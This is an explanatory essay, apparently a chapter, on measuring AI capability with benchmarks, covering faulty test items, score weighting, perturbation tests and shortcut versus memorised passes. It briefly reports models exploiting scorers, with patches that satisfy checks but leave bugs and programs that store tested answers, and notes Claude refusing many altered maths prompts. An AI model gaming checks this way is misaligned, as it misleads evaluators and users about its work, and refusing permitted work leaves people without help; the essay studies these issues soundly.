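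OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher rate is about 587 of the 731 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so at least 105 of the passes came from broken tasks. Checks that covered too little explain at most about 69 of these. In the others, the model met a requirement that the description omitted or misstated, either because it guessed well or because it had memorized the original solution.

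A faulty test item can favour models that have seen the answer over those that haven't. In one task from SWE-bench Verified, the checks required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't specify. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

Weak checks may distort scores just as badly. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a program that generates plausible but wrong patches, finds the ones that a benchmark's checks accept, and writes new checks to catch them. It strengthened the checks for 251 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and the new checks rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches. The five leading systems lost 14.6 points on average, and all of the top 30 changed rank. Some of the new checks may be too strict, so some of the rejected patches may have been correct.

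Errors in mathematics problems mostly lower scores, because a model will rarely match a wrong official answer by accident. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The figure had risen to 42% when Epoch AI published the corrected version in June. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1-3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 of the 50 in Tier 4. If each of the 19 errors in Tier 4 made the right answer count as wrong, a flawless mathematician would have scored 62% on the original Tier 4. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models score higher on the corrected version and that their rankings are similar.

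Evaluators can find some faulty items from results alone. Zhuang and colleagues describe work on SQuAD in which items that strong models failed more often than weak ones had far more labelling errors. This method works only if the evaluator has results from many models.

The bug-fixing company can test its checks before it tests the model. For each report, it runs the checks on the maintainer's fix, another correct fix by a programmer who has read only the report, and a plausible but wrong fix. The checks should accept the first two and reject the last. The company should do this for all 200 reports, because if it inspects only those the model fails, it will correct the checks that wrongly reject patches, miss the ones that wrongly accept them, and end up with a pass rate that is too high.

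## Weighting the items and combining them into a score

Once the company has a pass or failure for each report, it has to combine the results into a score. The obvious method is a plain average, which gives every item the same weight, so choosing how many items of each kind to include also determines how much each kind counts.

*Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that has to find its way to a reward and succeeds in 50 of 100 trials. If the evaluator adds 1,000 trials with the reward directly in front of the agent, and the agent passes them all, its score rises from 50% to 95.5% (1,050 of 1,100), although it navigates no better than before.

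Burnell and colleagues suggest describing each trial by the features that should make it harder, such as the distance to the reward. The evaluator sorts the trials into cells by those features and averages the cells' pass rates. With one cell for the original trials and one for the trivial ones, the agent scores 75%, whether there are ten trivial trials or a thousand. But the weight each trial gets still depends on how the evaluator defines the cells. Splitting the trivial trials into two cells, for large and small rewards, would raise the score to 83.3%.

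All of these averages have the form

score = Σ*wᵢxᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*

where *xᵢ* is 1 if the model passes item *i* and 0 if it fails, and *wᵢ* is the item's weight. If the model attempts an item several times, *xᵢ* is the share of attempts that pass. Pooling all the attempts instead would give more weight to whichever items the evaluator happened to run most often.

| Weighting | Weight of an item | Claim it serves |
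|---|---|---|
| Equal items | 1 | The model's pass rate on this collection, or on the population from which the evaluator drew it at random |
| Equal families | 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of items in the family | Its average performance over kinds of task, each counting the same |
| Inverse square root | 1/√*n* | Its performance over a broad range of tasks, with some extra weight for large families |
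| Frequency in use | *p*/*q*, where *p* is the share of such cases in actual use and *q* their share in the test | The pass rate that users will see |
| Cost of failure | *c*·*p*/*q*, where *c* is the cost of failing on the case | The share of the possible losses that the model avoids |
| Discrimination | *a*, how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones | Which of several models is stronger |

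### One suite under three weightings

Suppose the company builds a second, smaller suite of 84 bugs in three families. A script made 64 of them by changing comparison signs in working code. Another 16 come from users' reports about time zones, and 4 involve two processes writing to the same file at once. A model fixes 60 of the comparison bugs, 8 of the time zone bugs and 1 of the file-writing bugs.

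| Family | Passes | Pass rate | Share of total weight: equal items | Equal families | Inverse square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison signs | 60 of 64 | 93.75% | 76.2% | 33.3% | 57.1% |
| Time zones | 8 of 16 | 50% | 19.0% | 33.3% | 28.6% |
| Simultaneous writes | 1 of 4 | 25% | 4.8% | 33.3% | 14.3% |
| **Score** | | | **82.1%** | **56.3%** | **71.4%** |

If each item is weighted by the inverse square root of its family's size, a family of *n* items has a total weight of *n*/√*n* = √*n*. The three families therefore have weights of 8, 4 and 2, and the score is (8 × 0.9375 + 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25)/14 = 71.4%.

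With equal items, the scripted bugs make up three quarters of the score only because they are easy to produce. If the script had made 640 of them and the model had fixed 600, the score would be 92.3%. With equal families, the company could add any number of scripted bugs without changing each family's share of the score, but one more pass among the four simultaneous-write bugs would raise the score by 8.3 points, compared with 1.2 under equal items and 3.6 under the inverse square root.

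A statistical argument supports a compromise between equal weight per item and equal weight per family. A family of 64 items provides 64 separate pieces of evidence if its results are independent, but only one if they always go together. If results within a family have a correlation of *ρ* and families differ from one another only by chance, the most precise average gives a family of *n* items a total weight proportional to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). This is equal weight per item at *ρ* = 0 and equal weight per family at *ρ* = 1. The square root of *n* is a rough substitute when *ρ* is unknown.

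METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models can work on their own, mainly measures the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) weighted each task by the inverse square root of the number of tasks in its family, so that large families would have less influence. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) still uses this weight, now for about 230 tasks in about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks. A family of 20 therefore counts about 4.5 times as much as a single unrelated task.

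METR found that dropping the family weights changed its results by less than 10%. Excluding some tasks, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero, had a much larger effect on one model. Removing the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cut the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from five long research problems on which the model did unusually well.

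An earlier revision had large effects too. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and updating 53. The estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 and fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes for a 2023 version of GPT-4. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new suite and to chance, and most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error. It also concluded that it needs to define the distribution of tasks it wants to measure. Without that definition, nobody can say which suite has the right mixture.

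Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, treating all the issues from one project as a family. Grouping the company's 200 reports by project would still give a score of 85% under all three weightings, because each of the twenty projects contributes ten reports.

### Frequency and cost

The model's rate over all reports is 74%, not 85% (see the previous section), and weighting by frequency in use gives that figure directly. The five busy projects account for 80% of all reports but only 25% of the test, so each of their items should have a weight of 80/25 = 3.2, and each item from the other fifteen a weight of 20/75, or about 0.27.

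Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, because 50 reports now determine four fifths of the score. The company's 200 reports give an estimate of the overall rate about as precise as 71 reports drawn at random from the full list would. Weighting also can't make up for kinds of bug that the test leaves out. If no item involves several files, *q* is zero for such bugs, and *p*/*q* is undefined.

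The right *p* depends on the user. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, pointed out that a plain average treats the items as a random sample of the cases that matter, although different uses involve different cases. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) measured the effect of the mixture by assembling test sets with several methods, each giving a different balance of subjects. A model's ranks under two of these methods differed significantly in 53.3% of comparisons in English and 54.4% in Korean. A company that mostly needs help with time zones may therefore do better with a model that is second in a general ranking.

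Costs can change the score even more than frequencies. Suppose the three families in the smaller suite make up 50%, 40% and 10% of real reports. Weighting by frequency gives a score of 69.4%. Now suppose an unfixed time-zone bug costs twice as much as a wrong comparison sign, and an unfixed simultaneous write, which can corrupt customers' files, costs twenty times as much. The model then avoids only 41.5% of the possible losses. But the four simultaneous-write bugs make up 61% of the weight in that figure, so the company should test more of them before relying on it.

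Cost weights also treat every failure on an item as equally bad. But a refusal wastes a few minutes, while a plausible patch that deletes data could be a disaster. It is better to weight outcomes rather than items, and to report the worst outcomes separately, because hundreds of small successes can offset one catastrophe in an average.

Estimates of value depend heavily on judgement. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), which proposes weighting items by their benefit to society, derives its weights from ranked lists of work activities. When it gave the activities on each list equal weight instead, the new ranking's correlation with the original was 0.33 for AI that automates work and 0.88 for AI that assists people. Using a different language model to judge the items also changed the rankings, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.50.

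### Items that separate strong models from weak ones

Item response theory gives more weight to items that distinguish better between models. In its simplest form, with one ability *θ*, the best estimate is the value at which

Σ*aᵢxᵢ* = Σ*aᵢPᵢ*(*θ*)

where *Pᵢ*(*θ*) is the chance that a model with ability *θ* passes item *i*. If two models take the same items, their results affect the estimate only through the sum on the left. A pass on an item with *a* = 2 adds four times as much to that sum as a pass on one with *a* = 0.5. An item's difficulty affects the comparison only if the models take different items.

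A simpler measure of discrimination is the correlation, across many models, between passing an item and the score on all the other items. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, calculated it for 567 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, using results from 66 older models. The correlation was 0.84 for one question but close to zero or negative for some others, meaning that models with high scores elsewhere were no more likely, or were less likely, to get those questions right. An evaluator should check questions with such low correlations for a wrong answer key before weighting them.

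These weights are useful for ranking models but not for estimating how many bugs a model will fix. If every current model can correct a misspelled menu label, that item doesn't help rank them, but it still matters to the estimate because users will keep reporting misspelled labels.

### The theory of capability behind an average

Jo and Wilson, who wrote the *Position* paper on theories of capability discussed earlier, argue that nearly all AI evaluations rely on *classical test theory* without saying so. The theory dates from the early twentieth century and treats a result as

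observed score = true score + random error

where the error averages zero and has nothing to do with the true score. An evaluator who reports average accuracy is in effect defining capability as the average true score over the questions, and treating every question as equally informative about it.

Jo and Wilson doubt that the error behaves this way when a model is sensitive to wording. They describe writing an item as drawing a question, then drawing a phrasing from all the natural ways of asking it. The effects of wording should cancel out over many phrasings. But a benchmark usually has only one phrasing per question, and the same few people or the same program write all of them, so the effects may not cancel.

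In their main experiment, they ran seven small open models (1 to 7 billion parameters) on eight tasks, each with between 146 and 500 questions. Four tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard and four from LMEntry, a set of elementary exercises such as choosing the longer of two words. For each question, they sampled 20 answers to the original wording and one answer to each of 20 other wordings.

Accuracy on the original wording differed from the average over the other wordings by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. On a rhyming task, the original wording lowered one Llama model's score and raised one Qwen model's score. On questions about causation, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model scored higher than the 4-billion-parameter one on the original wording but lower on the average over the others.

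Jo and Wilson also report that results on individual questions differed from the question's average by 10 to 50 points. This is much weaker evidence that wording matters. They sampled only one answer per wording, so each result was either 0 or 1. A model that answered correctly half the time at random would show a difference of 50 points even if wording had no effect.

They then analysed the results under four theories of capability. Average accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. However, one Qwen model was as accurate at spotting sarcasm as at judging whether words belong to a category, but its estimated ability was lower on sarcasm because those questions were easier.

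Scores differed more between the theories that divide capability into skills. The cognitive diagnostic model attributed poor performance on movie recommendations to weak social reasoning. The other theory used a Bayesian network, in which some skills depend on others. It treated world knowledge as a separate skill and attributed part of the failure to it, so it gave the tested models markedly higher scores for social reasoning from the same answers.

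Seven models are few for calibrating items, so the ability estimates are rough. The models were also weak even at the time. A smaller trial used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which newer models have since replaced. Rewording shifted accuracy by up to about 8 points on movie recommendations and somewhat more on graduate-level science questions. The disagreement about social reasoning matters more than the exact figures. It came from the evaluators' choice of skills, and collecting more answers would not resolve it.

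Jo and Wilson don't think any of the theories is always best. The company's claim is about the share of reports a model fixes, so an average weighted by frequency is appropriate. To claim that the model is good at tracing values across files, the company would need to assume a set of skills and defend that assumption.

### Weights chosen to suit a verdict

An evaluator who chooses the weights after seeing the results can often choose the winner. Suppose a second model fixes 48, 14 and 4 of the bugs in the smaller suite:

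| | Equal items | Equal families | Inverse square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 82.1% | 56.3% | 71.4% |
| Second model | 78.6% | 87.5% | 82.1% |

The first model scores higher when all items have equal weight, but the second scores higher under the other two weightings. If the company requires a score of 80%, only the higher-scoring model passes in each case. A model that does better in every family scores higher under any choice of family weights, so the evaluator should look at the results by family before arguing about weights.

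The best protection is to fix the weights beforehand. The company's claim record already does this by specifying that each report counts once. *CoEvoBench* (2026), which averages results from five benchmarks, sets its weights from the scores of two reference systems, one basic and one stronger. Each benchmark's weight is inversely proportional to the gap between the two scores, so matching the stronger system's improvement over the basic one adds the same amount to the average on any benchmark. The weights range from 7.4% to 29.1%. They are the same for every model tested and don't depend on how those models perform.

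Missing results can undo the effect of weighting. If a developer left out the simultaneous-write family, for example, the first model's average with families weighted equally would rise from 56.3% to 71.9%. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) uses descriptions of benchmarks to assign weights, and examines how gaps in the reported scores change the weights each model receives. A missing result should count as a failure, or the score should be treated as incomplete.

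The evaluator can also report the score under several weightings. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can set up the environment that a piece of software needs, gives partial credit for four stages of the work. When it changed from unequal to equal weights for the stages, it recalculated the old results, and the ranking of the seven models stayed the same. Its stricter measure requires success at all four stages, so the weights can't affect it. An earlier pilot had scored some stages by the share of checks passed. Because the tasks had different numbers of checks, this unintentionally gave checks different weights, and one failed check led to five different scores across seven tasks.

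Jo and Wilson recommend a similar comparison in their proposed *Evaluation Card*. Where feasible, evaluators would check whether their conclusions hold under other theories of capability. They would also state what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, and which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed.

Publishing the result on every item goes further, because readers can then apply their own weights. Jiang and colleagues argue that evaluation can't become a proper science without such data. They have started a collection, OpenEval, with more than 225,000 items from 64 benchmarks and over 8 million responses and scores. They also examined 1,000 simple deduction puzzles, each asking which animal another animal fears. The items fell into three groups that mostly corresponded to the correct answer, such as "wolf" or "mouse". Some of the differences between models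 thus seemed to come from a preference for naming certain animals rather than skill at deduction, which an average score can hide.

Item-level results also let outsiders test an evaluator's assumptions. METR's formula treats a task's difficulty for AI as rising steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs to complete it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recalculated the time horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without this assumption. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

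The main objection to publishing items is that they may end up in training data. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy widens the gap between those who have access to the items and everyone else, and that openness helps researchers detect leaks. This is a weak defence for a test that depends on unseen items, since detecting a leak doesn't make the items unseen again. A partial solution is to publish each item's result, family and estimated difficulty but not its text. METR does something similar by releasing its data but keeping most of its tasks private. Readers can then reweight the results, but they can't find a wrong answer key or notice that the puzzles with the same answer should be grouped together.

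## Checking that the passes came from the capability

However the company weights its bug reports, a patch that the model recited from memory adds as much to the score as one it worked out. Before treating passes as evidence of a capability, the evaluator has to rule out the other ways of getting them:

| How the model passes | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | It reproduces the published fix | New bugs, or old ones altered so that the published fix is wrong |
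| A shortcut that fits the items | It always edits the most recently changed file, and in this test that file always contains the fault | Reports where the fault is in an older file |
| Luck | It picks one of two plausible repairs at random | More items, and several attempts at each |
| Exploiting the scorer | Its patch satisfies the checks but leaves the bug in place | A maintainer who reads the patch |

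Psychologists learned to check whether animals passed tests by using the capability being tested. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the best-known case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a talk she gave in 2025. Clever Hans was a German horse who answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. People suspected his trainer of signalling to him, but Hans could also perform when the trainer was away, and an official study in 1904 declared his abilities genuine. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer, or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans was watching for the slight change in people's expressions when he reached the right number of taps.

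Sending the trainer away ruled out one explanation but did not test the correct one. An evaluator has the same problem, because a control tests only a particular rival explanation. The evaluator has to think of that explanation first and then find a case where it predicts a different result than the capability does.

### The perturbation test

Harding and Sharadin count only outputs that are directed at the task, so they need a way to tell which outputs those are. Their test uses *perturbations*, which are deliberate changes to an item. An output is directed at the task if

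1. the output changes when the evaluator changes the task, and
2. the output stays the same when the evaluator changes the input but not the task.

Here is what they would expect from a model that follows instructions:

| Prompt | Output | After changing 23 to 24 | After writing "plus" for "+" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 23 + 34?" | 57 | 58 | 57 | Passes both parts |
| "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" | 57 | 57 | 57 | Fails part 1 |
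| The same question, with an instruction to output a random number between 50 and 60 | 57 | Any number in that range | Any number in that range | Fails part 2 |

The evaluator can test the rival explanation in the same way. If the model is repeating the number the user dictated, changing "output 57" to "output 61" should change the answer, and changing "output" to "say" should not.

The test detects whether a model is attempting to add, even if it adds incorrectly. A model that answers 58 to the original question, 59 after the change to 24, and 58 again after the rewording passes both parts, although its answers are wrong.

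One change of each kind isn't enough. The model that picks random numbers will repeat its 57 after a single rewording one time in 11, but after each of three rewordings only one time in 1,331. It will also usually satisfy part 1, which requires only that the output change, so it is better to predict what the output should change to.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses the same logic. Models sometimes answered mathematics questions correctly with none of their written reasoning available. They might have worked out the answers silently or remembered them. To tell which, the researchers made small edits that changed the questions' meaning and, separately, paraphrased the questions. A model that remembers an answer should keep giving it after the edits and may stop giving it after the paraphrases.

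In Harding and Sharadin's evaluation protocol, the evaluator uses this test to choose which outputs to discard before calculating a success rate. Harding and Sharadin add that the model must be able to encounter such changes in use. If all the company's users write in English, translating a report into Korean is not a fair change.

For a bug report about invoices listing the newest item first, the evaluator might alter the report, code and checks so that newest first is correct and oldest first is the bug. A model that reproduces the published patch will then fail. The evaluator could also reword the original report or rename some variables. This may change the text of the patch, but the repaired code should behave the same way. With two changes of each kind, each report has five versions, including the original, so 200 reports require 1,000 runs under each set of conditions.

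Running each version only once would also mislead. Suppose the model uses the capability to work out a particular fix and succeeds in 85% of attempts, whatever the wording. After passing on the original report, it has a 72% chance (0.85²) of passing on both rewordings. An evaluator who required both passes would wrongly dismiss 28% of these original passes as coincidences. It is safer to run each version several times and compare the pass rates.

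Harding and Sharadin admit several limits:

- The test can't separate two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour, such as understanding a text and merely being sensitive to which words occur together.
- It needs changes of both kinds. In translation, almost any change to a sentence changes the correct answer, so there may be nothing to use for part 2.
- Nobody knows how much rewording takes an item far enough from what a model has memorised.
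- Behaviour always fits more than one explanation, and evaluators can't make the assumptions about models that they would make about people.

### Altered items, old and new models

The result on BERT described in the first section comes from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), who traced most of the model's success to three simple rules. One of these rules checks only for shared words, so it would accept "the dog chased the cat" as following from "the dog was chased by the cat".

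*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) did something similar for arithmetic by turning GSM8K's word problems into templates and filling them with new names and numbers. *GSM-SEM* (2026) notes that studies using altered benchmarks have mostly tested older or smaller models, which lost a lot of accuracy, and that the few leading models tested lost less. It offers a way to test newer models by rewriting the story around a problem while keeping the calculation and answer. Each run produces new versions, so developers can't simply train on a published set.

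*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 mechanical changes to the text of AIME problems and tested eight models. Frontier models lost little accuracy, except for Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average and up to 100% on particular changes. Claude's refusals are non-attempts in Harding and Sharadin's sense, so they are not evidence that it can't do the mathematics.

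Familiar content still helps models. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the people, places and other entities in documents with fictitious ones and asked nine models to reason about the contents. All nine did significantly worse on questions whose answers changed with the replacement. On questions whose answers stayed the same, results ranged from a fall of 6.0 points to a rise of 1.5, and only three models fell significantly. The contrast suggests that models partly rely on what they already know about the real entities, because if unfamiliar names only made documents harder to read, scores should have fallen on both sets of questions. The falls were modest. Among arithmetic questions with changed answers, six models dropped significantly, by 4.7% to 7.2%.

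Pleiss and Schiffer (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested models on chess positions ranging from common ones, which a model could handle from memory, to completely novel ones. In positions with few precedents, base models played no better than at random, and every model proposed illegal moves much more often. Newer models did better than older ones, but progress was much slower on unfamiliar positions. Finding the best move may be harder in an unfamiliar position, but the rules for moving pieces are the same, so difficulty alone does not easily explain the illegal moves.

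### Steady averages and unsteady answers

Irrelevant changes to test items can affect results even when the average stays the same. If ten answers in a hundred go from right to wrong and ten go from wrong to right, accuracy is unchanged, but a fifth of the results are different.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured this by putting about 10,000 tokens of invented words in front of benchmark questions. They sampled 20 answers to each question alone and 20 with the nonsense in front, two for each of ten different passages. These are the results for four models, without reasoning, on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test:

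| Model | Accuracy without nonsense | Change in accuracy | Average change per question, ignoring direction | Average fall in the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

The last two columns would be above zero even if the nonsense did nothing. For a question that a model gets right half the time, two sets of 20 answers will differ in accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average by chance. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by drawing both sets from the answers given without nonsense, and subtracted it from the figures above.

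The questions affected differed from model to model, and changes in one model's results were on average uncorrelated with changes in another's, so ambiguous questions are probably not the cause. Even ten tokens of nonsense had some effect.

Most of these flips don't look like missing capabilities. When GPT-5.4 got worse on an MMLU-Pro question, the most common reason was a new calculation error. These errors largely disappeared when the model reasoned at length, and even a little reasoning sharply reduced its instability. For the older GPT-4.1, asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the average fall in the worst tenth from 19.7 to 6.4 points. More reasoning didn't always help, and some questions remained badly affected.

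A model that passes an item but fails part 2 of the perturbation test may be doing the task unreliably, so an evaluator should not discard every such pass. Unreliability should lower the model's success rate, but the item should stay in the count. Failing part 2 is strong evidence of coincidence only when the failures follow a pattern that a particular rival explanation predicts, such as success on the published wording and failure on all others.

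### Telling shortcuts from memory

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) returned to the task on which BERT had used crude rules. In this task, a model classifies a hypothesis as following from a premise, contradicting it, or doing neither. They deleted all the nouns from the items, leaving many that people find hard or impossible to judge.

On MNLI, an old and widely used benchmark, Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9% on intact items and about 68% with the nouns removed. Guessing scores 33.3%, so the model kept 63% of its advantage over chance. On ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models, it kept only 29%. Every system that answered without reasoning kept more on MNLI (36% to 72%) than on ANLI (14% to 29%). Grok 4.7, which always reasons first, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, though Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested it on only 400 items per task.

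A model could still answer correctly with the nouns removed because it has memorized the MNLI items, or because the remaining words indicate the answer. People who wrote contradictions for MNLI often used words such as "not" and "never", so a model can do better than chance without reading the premise.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found little evidence that memorization explained the passes. They searched public training data for the premises and compared the items they found with the rest. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a significant difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four. But the search found only exact copies, mostly of premises rather than whole items.

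They then had two language models write new items that none of the tested models could have seen. Some imitated MNLI's style and others avoided its known cues. Volunteers checked the labels. The table shows how much of their advantage over chance the models kept:

| What the models saw | MNLI-style items | Items without the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

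Every model tested did relatively better on MNLI-style items when words like "not" remained, and relatively worse when they were removed. Memory can't explain this because the items were new. A general difference in difficulty can't explain it either, because it would favour the same set in both rows. However, the two sets also differed in other ways, such as length, and usually only one volunteer checked each item.

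With nothing deleted, the models scored 93% to 98% on the items without cues, so they could use a shortcut when one was available but didn't need it. An evaluator can't tell from MNLI scores alone whether a model relies on the cues or draws the inference. Finding a shortcut in a benchmark shows that passes are weak evidence of the capability, but it doesn't show that the model lacks it.

Prior knowledge can produce passes as well. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also removed the evidence passages from yes-or-no questions in BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark. Models kept 64% to 89% of their advantage over chance, probably because they already knew the biology. Passes on these questions can therefore support a claim about biomedical knowledge, but not a claim about reading papers.

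Evaluators can also write items on which familiar patterns lead to the wrong answer. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described invented languages with rare or unknown features and asked models to write in or translate into them, without examples of correct output. They ran GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two configurations of Qwen 50 times on each rule. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most models followed most of the rules. Some translations matched the answer key exactly.

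These results count against the strong claim that models only reproduce surface patterns of words, since those patterns often favoured a wrong answer. Zimmerman and colleagues present them as proof that models can sometimes follow an unfamiliar rule, but not that they do so reliably. The tasks were hard, some models did much worse than others, and the results come from only the first part of a larger project. Of the four readings of "can", they support "at least once".

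### Is the capability missing, or is the item harder?

Changing 23 to 24 in "23 + 34" leaves the sum about as easy as before, but changing it to 28 adds a carry. If a model gets 24 + 34 right and 28 + 34 wrong, it may have memorised sums, it may be able to add only when there is nothing to carry, or it may be able to carry but less reliably.

Psychologists have argued over the same problem for years. Mitchell describes a 2007 experiment in which infants watched one puppet help another up a hill and a third push it down, and nearly all the infants then reached for the helper. In 2012 another team noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scene. When they changed which scene had the bouncing, infants preferred the puppet from that scene. One of the original researchers replied in 2015 that other small changes in the new scenes might have kept infants from seeing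 that the climber had a goal. A replication across 37 laboratories, published in 2024, found no significant preference for the helper.

One way to separate the two explanations is to give the altered items to people. Mitchell and Martha Lewis tested analogies between strings of letters, such as "abc is to abd as pqrs is to what?", using alphabets in an unfamiliar order. People did about as well as with the normal alphabet, but GPT-3 and some later GPT models, all now long out of date, did substantially worse. This makes it less likely that the altered items were simply harder, though a change can make an item harder for a model without making it harder for people.

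The reversal in the table above is stronger evidence because it requires no assumption about how hard the items are for humans. If a shortcut explains the passes, deleting its cue should lower scores more on items that contain the cue than on items that don't. A different deletion that leaves the cue in place should lower scores more on the items without the cue.

An evaluator can also supply the answer to the step that might have caused the failure. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) did this for models that process images and video. They divided ten tasks into 46 smaller ones and recorded which depended on which. They then tested 12 models on each smaller task in three conditions: with no help, with correct answers to the steps it depends on, and with wrong answers to those steps.

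Without help, the models solved 41% of the cognitive tasks, fewer than in any other category. With correct answers to the earlier steps, they solved 72%, so more than half of the apparent reasoning failures disappeared. On spatial and temporal tasks, 72% to 75% of the errors remained even with those answers, which is better evidence of a missing capability. One step usually mattered most, and giving the models only the answer to that step produced 84% of the improvement they got from having all the answers. It was rarely the step on which they scored worst.

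Correcting earlier mistakes may not account for all of the rise from 41% to 72% on cognitive tasks. In 10 of the 12 models, even *wrong* answers to the earlier steps raised performance on these tasks. A supplied answer may show the model how to break the problem down or what form the solution takes.

The bug-fixing company could take the 30 reports the model failed and tell it which file contains each fault. If the model then fixes 20 of them, it mostly has trouble finding bugs, not repairing them. Those 20 still count as failures under the claim record, because users won't say which file is at fault.

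### When a shortcut works everywhere

Harding and Sharadin hold that a shortcut that works in every case is a way of having the ability. Many people resist this view because they want a right answer to come from the right process.

An example in *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) makes the view more appealing. Each cell in a row contains 0 or 1. At every step, each cell changes to the sum of itself and its right-hand neighbour, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. The task is to find the value of one cell after 1,024 steps. Simulating the process takes 524,800 updates. But whenever the number of steps is a power of two, as 1,024 is, the starting values of the cells in between cancel out. The answer is then the sum of the starting values of two cells, the one in question and the one 1,024 places to its right.

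A program using this rule can solve the problem when the number of steps is a power of two, and it arguably shows a better grasp of the problem than the simulator does. After three steps, however, the answer depends on four cells, and adding only the two at the ends gives the wrong result for half of all possible rows. The shortcut is therefore the capability if the target domain contains only powers of two, but not if it contains every number of steps. A test made up of powers of two would not distinguish the shortcut from the broader capability.

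Mitchell's group found a less obvious case in ConceptARC, a set of puzzles about basic concepts such as inside and outside. The solver sees grids of coloured squares before and after a transformation, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The group asked OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models for both the new grid and the rule. When the models produced the right grid, they gave the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The models' other rules were wrong, or fitted the examples without using the intended concept.

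All the correct grids count towards a claim that the model solves these puzzles. The unintended rules matter if the claim is that it has the concept of "inside", because they will probably fail on other puzzles about insides. A model may also state a rule that it didn't use. The dispute is mostly about what the evaluator wants to claim. Harding and Sharadin are right when the claim is defined by a set of cases, such as fixing users' bugs, but their critics are right when it is about a broader construct that includes cases the shortcut doesn't fit.

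Even after evaluators agree on the domain, they see only a sample of it, and a shortcut that works on 200 bug reports may fail on the next 200. If the faulty file was always the most recently edited one, a system could pass by picking that file, so the evaluators should look for bugs that went unnoticed for years and test the system on those.

### Tests that pass bad work and fail good work

When a model does a task with tools, such as editing a project or running an experiment, an automatic scorer usually inspects the final result. Sunehag calls a test *sound* if every output that passes it meets the intended goal, and *complete* if every output that meets the goal passes.

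| | Meets the goal | Doesn't meet the goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the test** | Correct pass | False pass: the test isn't sound |
| **Fails the test** | False fail: the test isn't complete | Correct fail |

A pass on a sound test shows that the model met the goal, and a failure on a complete test shows that it did not. A test needs both properties for both results to be conclusive. Tests that require a function name missing from the task description are incomplete because they can fail correct solutions, and tests that cover too little of the task are unsound because they can pass incorrect ones.

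In Sunehag's example, a program should calculate some function correctly for every input, but it is tested on only a finite number of them. Any correct program passes, so the test is complete. But a program that stores the tested inputs with their answers, and returns wrong answers for the rest, also passes. However many inputs the evaluator adds, another such program could pass unless the test covers every possible input.

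The two kinds of error have opposite effects on the score:

pass rate − true success rate = rate of false passes − rate of false fails

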